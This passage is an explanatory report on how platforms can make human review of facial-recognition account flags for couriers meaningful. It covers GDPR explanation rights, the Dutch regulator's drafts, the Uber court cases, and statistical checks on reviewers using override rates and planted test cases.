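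Device and location history may help show who was working when the flagged selfie was taken. If the courier has used the same phone for eight months and her route that evening looked like all her others, an impostor is less likely. The history can also mislead, since a courier may have bought a new phone or may share one with a relative. Location data reveal where she lives and how she spends her day, so the agent should see a short answer, such as "same device as in the last 50 sessions", rather than a map.

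If the courier explains why her appearance has changed, she may disclose information about her health or religion, which the GDPR protects as sensitive data. The agent can ask whether her appearance has changed without asking why. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a request for information can itself be a heavy burden on the person, and it wants training to cover when to ask and what the alternatives are.

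Given these drawbacks, the agent should first check what the platform already holds, such as earlier selfies, then ask for a new photo, and suggest a call only if the photo leaves real doubt.

### How much time the reviewer has

The Dutch authority sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it says that less time makes human intervention less meaningful. It is also wary of daily targets. A speaker in Canada's Parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, used the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person looks over for three to five seconds.

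The draft recommends timing agents in a trial before launch, which can give a platform a realistic figure for review time. Opening two photos and judging them might take three minutes, while checking earlier selfies and reading a courier's reply might take eight. At 1,000 flags a day, the extra five minutes per flag add up to about 83 hours a day, or roughly twelve more agents. The actual increase would be smaller, because an agent who recognises the courier at once can clear her without the additional steps.

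*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that hurried reviewers rely more on the software. It is more useful to drop the quota for cases that may end in termination than to disable the "confirm" button for a minute. The delay would not solve the problem, since a reviewer can spend it looking at something else.

### What the reviewer may decide

The Dutch authority specified in its decision against Uber that a human review must be able to change the outcome, according to Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*. A line in a job description is not enough to give a reviewer that ability. In one of the draft's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown him how to change it in the system.

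Fear can stop reviewers from changing a decision, just as a missing button can. The draft describes Polish job centres where staff rarely went against the algorithm. A handbook told them that the system recorded every change they made to a jobseeker's profile, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles because "the Ministry will check it".

Reviewers who can only choose "confirm" or "reject" have to pick one even when the case is unclear. They should also be able to answer "cannot tell", ask for evidence and replace an outdated profile photo. Clearing a courier should take no more clicks or approvals than upholding the flag. It should also remove the flag from any tally of past failures, because otherwise it may count against the courier months later.

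Agents with this authority will let some impostors through. The platform can limit the damage by getting a quick second opinion when an agent wants to clear a case that involves a passenger's complaint. One respondent to the consultation advised writing down what an assessor should do when in doubt, and others suggested letting assessors record that they disagree with the algorithm. Such a record is valuable when a supervisor makes the final decision, because it shows that someone who examined the photos would have decided differently.

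### When the account holder is heard

A platform can hear from the courier before it decides, only on appeal, or never. Hearing from her before the decision is best for her, because her explanation can still prevent the loss of income. The agent needs to write to her only when he is inclined to uphold the flag.

The message has to give the worker enough detail to respond. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* describes the Dutch data protection authority's view that an explanation should let people check whether the data are accurate and challenge the decision. For a face check, that means telling her which selfie failed and when it was taken, and where possible showing her both the selfie and the photo it was compared with. If the selfie may show somebody else, sending it to her could disclose that person's image, so the agent might first ask where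 she was working at the time.

A notice inside the app reaches whoever is holding the phone, who may be the impostor. An email or call using the contact details from registration is more likely to reach the account holder, though an account holder who rents out her account will answer too.

While a platform waits for a worker's reply, it risks letting an impostor keep working if the account stays open, or shutting out an innocent courier if it doesn't. For a food courier with an ordinary record, it makes sense to leave the account open and set a short deadline for the reply. If a passenger reports that the driver did not look like the photo, there is more reason to lock the account during the wait, but a human agent should decide that before the account is locked.

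### One false flag, two reviews

Suppose a courier takes a selfie at night. She has had short hair and glasses since the spring, but her profile photo is from 2020. Although both photos show her, the software gives them a similarity score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.70, and flags her account.

| | Nominal review | Meaningful review |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees first | A red banner, "Face mismatch: suspected account sharing", above two thumbnails | Two full-size photos with their dates, in a queue that also contains selfies that passed |
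| His first judgement | None recorded | "Cannot tell. Selfie dark, profile photo six years old" |
| What he sees next | The score, 0.41 | The score and threshold, her last five selfies, and a note that the phone is the usual one |
| What he does | Clicks "confirm" after six seconds | Finds the glasses and short hair in two earlier selfies, and asks her for a photo under a lamp |
| What she can say | Nothing until she appeals | That she changed her hair and glasses in April |
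| What he writes | "Mismatch confirmed" | "Same person. New photo agrees with flagged selfie in ears, jaw and a scar on the eyebrow. Low score probably due to darkness and old profile photo" |
| What happens | The account closes | She keeps working, he updates her profile photo, and the flag no longer counts against her |

The second agent spends about eight minutes on the case, and the platform leaves the account open for half an hour while the account holder finds a lamp. He writes down features that another person can check against the photos, because a note that says "mismatch confirmed" only repeats the flag.

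The same steps could also have led to termination. If the courier's sister had taken the selfie, the new photo would have shown no scar on the eyebrow, and the agent could have asked the courier who was delivering at 9.40.

### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Some critics think effort spent on better reviews can be misplaced. The Dutch authority's draft cites Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and reports a warning, discussed by Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, at a 2024 event, that reviewers can take the blame for harm caused by the choice to use an algorithm or by its poor design. Human intervention is then only a superficial fix for a process that was already flawed.

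Respondents to the consultation also said that a reviewer's presence can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone responsible. A platform might set a high threshold, buy a weak algorithm and give agents ten seconds per case. If a courier then wrongly loses her account, the platform can blame "human error", as Uber did in the cases of Imran and Manjang.

The authority accepts much of this. It tells organisations to keep responsibility for the whole process rather than shift it onto assessors. It also warns that focusing on human intervention can distract from whether an algorithm should make this kind of decision at all. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, likewise told the authority that the mere presence of a human is not enough.

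The critics are right that review cannot justify a face check that is unlawful, like Foodinho's, or needlessly inaccurate. But that is no reason for a platform to remove the agents while it still uses the software, because wrongly flagged couriers would then have nobody to correct the mistake.

A platform can answer part of the criticism by using its reviewers' findings to change the system. If agents clear 300 flags a month because the selfies were too dark, the remedy is a brighter camera screen or an automatic request for another photo, so that the next 300 couriers don't need a review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report on human oversight on 23 September 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report's checklist includes reviews of the whole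 system after failures, according to the law firm DLA Piper. If the same false flags keep arriving after agents have explained the cause, the platform is using its reviewers to correct errors that it could prevent.

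## Checking from the records whether a review was real

A well-designed review can still become a formality when agents face a backlog, so a platform has to check what they do. The best evidence comes from slipping test cases with known answers into their normal work. Routine statistics, such as how often agents reject a flag, are easy to misread. An account holder can usually obtain only the records of her own case, and she may have to fight for those.

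### How many rightful holders a review saves

Suppose a platform runs 1,000,000 selfie checks, each on a different courier. Impostors take 0.5% of the selfies, or 5,000, and the software catches 98% of them, which gives 4,900 true flags. It wrongly flags only 0.5% of the 995,000 rightful account holders, but that gives 4,975 false flags. Just over half of the 9,875 flags are therefore false.

The table shows what four reviewers would do with this queue. The 15% and 30% error rates come from the earlier example of response bias, where the assumed effect is stronger than the one experiments found in volunteers.

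| Reviewer | False flags confirmed | Impostors cleared | Share of flags overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal, confirms everything | 4,975 | 0 | 0% |
| Independent, 15% error | about 746 | 735 | 50% |
| Swayed by the flag, 30% error | about 1,490 | about 290 | 38% |
| Coin toss | about 2,490 | 2,450 | 50% |

The independent reviewer saves about 4,230 rightful account holders from termination, while the nominal reviewer saves none. Because the nominal reviewer also clears no impostors, a platform that learns of mistakes only from passengers will never notice the ones he makes.

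The 15% is probably optimistic for a real queue, because the rightful account holders whom software rejects tend to be hard for people to match too.

### What a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers must agree before the platform closes an account, the chance that both wrongly confirm a false flag is

p² + ρp(1−p)

Here p is each reviewer's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, their errors are independent, and if ρ is 1, they always make the same mistakes. The first term is the chance that both make a mistake on the same case if their errors are independent. The second is the extra chance due to their tendency to go wrong on the same cases.

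With p at 0.15 and independent errors, the formula gives 2.25%, or about 112 of the 4,975 false flags. With a correlation of 0.5, it gives 8.625%, or about 429. A single reviewer would confirm 746, so the second reviewer prevents 634 wrongful terminations in the first case and 317 in the second. This benefit falls linearly as the correlation rises, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer prevents no wrongful terminations.

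Two reviewers' errors are correlated when both see the same flag, when one sees the other's answer, or when the selfie is too dark. Hiding their answers from each other therefore removes only some of the correlation.

Requiring reviewers to agree before terminating an account also lets more impostors through. If every disagreement clears the courier, two independent reviewers who each miss 15% of impostors will clear about 1,360 of them, compared with 735 for one reviewer. The rule prevents 634 wrongful terminations but clears 625 more impostors. The platform can do better by asking for a new photo when reviewers disagree.

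A platform can estimate the correlation between two reviewers' mistakes by giving both the same test cases. If each wrongly confirms 30 of 200 false flags, independent reviewers should share four or five of those mistakes. With a correlation of 0.5, they would share about 17.

### Why an override rate proves little

A reviewer who judged each case independently could override half of the facial recognition flags, but so would one who decided by flipping a coin. An override rate of 50% therefore can't show that anyone looked at the photos.

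A low override rate can be just as misleading. Suppose much better software still catches 4,900 impostors but wrongly flags only 0.01% of rightful holders, or about 100 people. A reviewer who is right 99% of the time will clear nearly all of those 100 and, by mistake, 49 impostors. The reviewer will then have overridden about 148 of 5,000 flags, or 3%, which looks like rubber-stamping. An agent who confirms everything except a random 3% of cases would have the same override rate but would clear only about three of the 100 rightful holders.

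The override rate can be interpreted only with an estimate of how many flags are false. Without one, a platform with excellent software that truthfully reports a 3% override rate could look worse than a careless competitor that reports 40%. This matters in court, because the CJEU in SCHUFA relied on how often banks followed the score, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal criticised Uber for providing no numbers.

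Even with the better software, about 100 of 5,000 flags would be wrong, and a reviewer who recognises 85% of the wrongly flagged couriers would clear about 85. If the reviewer has cleared nobody, either the software almost never makes a mistake or the reviewer is not checking the flags.

Comparing agents is more informative if the platform assigns flags at random. If one agent overrides 2% of several thousand flags and another overrides 30%, chance cannot explain the gap, and at least one agent's reviews need a closer look. If the platform instead sends difficult cases to its best agents, the same gap may be harmless.

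A target for overrides would make the statistic useless, because an agent who must clear 10% of flags will clear impostors when he runs out of doubtful cases.

### Planting cases with known answers

A platform can follow the Dutch data protection authority's advice on planted cases by recruiting people who agree to the use of their photos, pairing two pictures of the same person, and putting the pair in the review queue flagged as a mismatch. An attentive reviewer should override the flag.

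Suppose reviewers override 30 of 60 planted false flags. Their catch rate is 50%, and the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result is about 38% to 62% (95% Wilson interval). Reviewers who confirmed every flag would have caught none, so someone is disagreeing with the software at least some of the time. But these reviewers caught far fewer than the 51 expected from reviewers with a 15% error rate.

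Random guessing could also produce this result, so the platform has to plant impostors as well. A reviewer who clears everybody would catch all 60 false flags but also clear every planted impostor.

Sixty cases are enough to assess a team but too few to judge individual agents reliably. If 12 agents get five cases each, one who catches all five could still have a true catch rate of about 57%. The interval is calculated as if each case were an independent trial, so it should be wider if a few agents account for most of the misses. With 240 cases, a result of 50% would have an interval of about 44% to 56%.

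Planted cases have weaknesses of their own:

- If the planted photos are sharper than real selfies, agents will do better on them than on real flags, and may learn to recognise them.
- Agents who hear that a test is running may slow down for a week.
- A platform that chooses its own test pairs can choose easy ones. An outside auditor could choose the pairs and keep the answers.
- The test has to use the normal screen, quota and staff. Otherwise it measures how well agents can review rather than how they do.

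Even a fair test measures reviewers' work over a period, so it can't establish whether someone reviewed a particular decision. A 90% catch rate in June makes it more plausible that somebody examined a courier's photos that month, but confirming this requires evidence from her own file.

### What the ordinary records can show

Most platforms already record some of what their agents do, and these records cover real cases.

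| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead or be gamed |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Hundreds of six-second terminations leave little room for comparing faces | An agent may recognise a courier at once, or leave a case open during a break; a forced delay before "confirm" raises the average |
| What the agent opened | Whether he enlarged both photos or checked earlier selfies | Opening a photo does not prove that he looked at it; the screen may open files by itself, or agents may click through every tab |
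| Written reasons | Whether he named features that another person can check | A careful agent may write little; a careless one can paste a standard phrase or let software write it |
| Overrides by reviewer | Which agents never disagree with the software, or nearly always do | Agents may have different kinds of cases; a target encourages arbitrary overrides |
| Successful appeals | Mistakes that the first review missed | Many people never appeal; a platform can make appeals difficult, or restore accounts without counting them as successes |

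Written reasons are the most useful record for checking an individual case. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that some respondents to the Dutch authority's consultation thought it could matter how far an assessor must be able to justify a decision. A second person can check a reason such as "selfie shows attached earlobes, profile photo shows free ones" and may find it wrong, whereas "facial features differ" would fit any flag.

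The records are harder to fake together than separately. If the log shows that an agent opened a case and confirmed the flag six seconds later without enlarging either photo, a paragraph of detailed reasons probably came from a template. An auditor can also take a sample of written reasons, remove the verdicts, and ask somebody else to match each one to the right pair of photos, which won't be possible if the reasons are stock phrases.

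#### Why few successful appeals prove little

Suppose the platform in the first example uses the independent reviewer. It closes 4,911 accounts, 746 of them (15%) wrongly. If a fifth of the wrongly removed couriers appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the platform restores about 75 accounts. It can then truthfully announce that only 1.5% of terminations were overturned on appeal, which is a tenth of the real error rate.

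A fifth may even be too high. PPC Land reports survey research in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in when a computer makes a decision about them. A courier may also find another job before her appeal is heard, or give up because she can't say what was wrong with a comparison she has never seen.

#### Keeping the evidence long enough

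Records help only if they still exist when someone asks for them, and Uber could not check Manjang's selfie when it reconsidered his case. Platforms have good reason to delete facial images quickly, which also benefits couriers. But a reasonable compromise is to keep the two photos until the deadline for an appeal or legal claim has passed, allow access to them only for the dispute, and keep the log of the agent's actions for longer.

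The platform should also create the record during the review. A statement that an agent writes a year later, after the courier has sued, depends on his memory of one case among thousands and on what his employer hopes he will say.

### What an account holder can ask for

A courier can use Article 15 of the GDPR to request a copy of her personal data, including the photos of her and the score that the software calculated. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also request information about the logic of an automated decision.

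Lawyers long disagreed about how much a company must explain under Article 15(1)(h). According to Metikoš, Sandra Wachter and two colleagues argued in 2017 that a company only had to describe in advance how its system worked in general. On that view, people had no right to learn why the system had decided against them.

The Court of Justice rejected that view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it provided also suggested her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

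The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result. However complex the system is, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

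An explanation of a failed face check could be short: "The software compared your selfie of 3 May, 21.40, with your profile photo from 2020. It gave a score of 0.41, and we require 0.70. Your selfie of 2 May, taken in daylight, scored 0.83." A courier would learn from this which photos mattered and that the lighting probably caused the failure, neither of which she could learn from the software's source code.

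The words "actually applied" also help someone who has received conflicting reasons. The Court said that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real assessment if this differed from the one it had shown CK. A platform that first accuses a courier of sharing her account and then mentions a failed selfie should likewise have to explain which reason led to the termination.

#### The gap in this right

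The Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited the right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions. A courier who suspects that her review was nominal therefore needs evidence of this to claim the explanation, but she wants the explanation partly to get that evidence.

She can reduce the problem by asking for the explanation of the software and the records of what the reviewer did in the same request. If the platform answers that a person decided, it should be able to say when he opened the case and what he wrote. If it can't, she has a reason to tell a court that the decision was automated. She can ask for log entries about the handling of her case whichever answer the platform gives, because they are arguably her personal data. In countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive, most platform workers are entitled to written reasons even when a person made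 the decision.

A courier's request for her own data does not cover the team's override rates or the results of planted cases, since these are not data about her. A data protection authority can demand them, because the GDPR lets it obtain any information it needs for its work from a company. A court may also order their disclosure in a lawsuit. A courier is well placed to show that nobody examined her photos, but a regulator or a union with many members is better placed to show a pattern across cases.

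#### When a platform claims a trade secret

A platform may argue that its threshold or fraud rules are trade secrets. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU held that the company must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court applied the same procedure to other people's personal data. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access where it would compromise a business secret.

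The argument against disclosure is stronger for some records than for others. Telling the courier that the match threshold is 0.70 gives an impostor little help, since he can't change his face to reach it. A rule about suspicious login times and locations is more sensitive, because somebody who rents an account could adapt to it. Disclosing how long an agent spent on her case would not expose anything about the algorithm. If the platform is worried about the agent's privacy, it can identify him by a number, such as "reviewer 14".

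### What happened when Uber had to explain

The drivers who won their appeal in April 2023 still had to get the explanation from Uber. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, but had sufficiently explained its decision about a third, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023).

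The union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that Uber supplied more information about the human review that the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but no meaningful information about the profiling, factors or logic that the software had used. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated, and that it had to protect its security and trade secrets. The judge refused to reopen the question of whether the decisions were automated and wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately.

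The ADCU supported the drivers, so its summary is one side's view, but Eurofound records the same penalties of €584,000 plus €4,000 for each further day. The money was owed to the drivers, unlike a regulator's fine, and the judge refused to cap it.

The ruling shows other account holders that a platform can respond by describing the people who were supposed to check a decision, even after a court has found that software made it. That description does not explain the decision. This route can also be slow. The drivers had won in April, but in October two of them still did not know why the software had flagged them.

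Even making an access request can be difficult. In a decision of 11 December, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) examined how drivers could reach Uber's digital form for these requests. According to PPC Land, the resulting €10 million fine covered obstructed access requests and unclear retention terms. Uber is contesting the fine.

### The Dutch draft on explanations

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a draft on what an explanation of an automated decision should contain. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the draft covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it would cover a termination after a nominal review.

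The draft distinguishes a general explanation, which a company gives everyone in advance, from a specific one, which it gives on request. The general explanation could be part of a privacy statement. The specific one must include the personal data used as factors, the weight of each factor, intermediate results such as scores, and the connection between the data and the outcome. A company normally has one month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex and it says so within the first month.

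Some of the draft's requirements would rule out messages that platforms commonly send. It cites a 2024 Amsterdam judgment that found words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" too unclear, so "Your account may have been used by another person" would not be acceptable. Under the draft, a language model's account of its own decision also does not count as an explanation, because the model cannot examine its own parameters. If a support chatbot made the decision, the platform therefore can't just tell the courier to ask the chatbot for the reason.

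It is less certain how the draft would apply to facial recognition itself. One technique it discusses calculates how much each factor contributed to a result. This works for income in a loan application, but a courier would gain little from hearing that the area around her left eye contributed 12%. The draft also describes comparative explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different. It mentions a Finnish case in which a man who was refused a loan learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. Comparing a selfie with an earlier photo that passed gives the same kind of explanation.

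The authority admits that these techniques have limits, citing a study which found that none of them yet explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. It sees no adequate technique for the most opaque systems, and says a company must work out whether it will be able to explain such a system's decisions before using it. A platform can at least show the courier the two photos and let her judge the match herself.

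The draft follows the Court of Justice on trade secrets. Hogan Lovells notes that a general concern about secrecy or people gaming the system is not enough to justify limiting an explanation, and that the company must tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why. It must also tell her that she can complain to the authority or go to court.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a conference programme entry, says the regulator planned to publish the guidance later that year. Until the final version appears, a courier can cite the draft to show how the regulator reads the law, but the judgment in C-203/22 carries more legal weight.

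### Questions to put to a platform

The Dutch authority has suggested questions for companies to ask themselves, such as whether the interface gives a reliability score for the result, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. A platform can answer many such questions by describing its design. The questions below require records, so a platform can't answer them by saying "we have robust human review."

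An account holder can ask about her own case:

1. Which photos did the software compare, when was each taken, and what were the score and the threshold?
2. Did anything else count towards the termination, such as a new phone or an earlier failed check?
3. At what time did the software lock the account, when did a person first open the case, and when did he decide?
4. What did he open, and did he record an answer before he saw the flag?
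5. What difference between the two faces did he write down?
6. If a second person reviewed the case, could she see the first person's answer?
7. Could either of them have restored the account without a supervisor's approval?

A regulator, a union or a court can ask about the whole system:

1. How many flags did the software raise last year, how many did reviewers override, and how does the platform estimate how many were false?
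2. How many planted false flags and planted impostors did reviewers get right, and who chose the photos?
3. When two people review the same test cases, how many mistakes do they share?
4. In how many terminations did the reviewer spend less than 30 seconds on the case?
5. What happens to an agent who overrides more flags than his colleagues?
6. How many people appealed, how many succeeded, and how many other accounts did the platform restore without recording a successful appeal?
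7. Does the platform delete the photos and the review log before the time for an appeal runs out?
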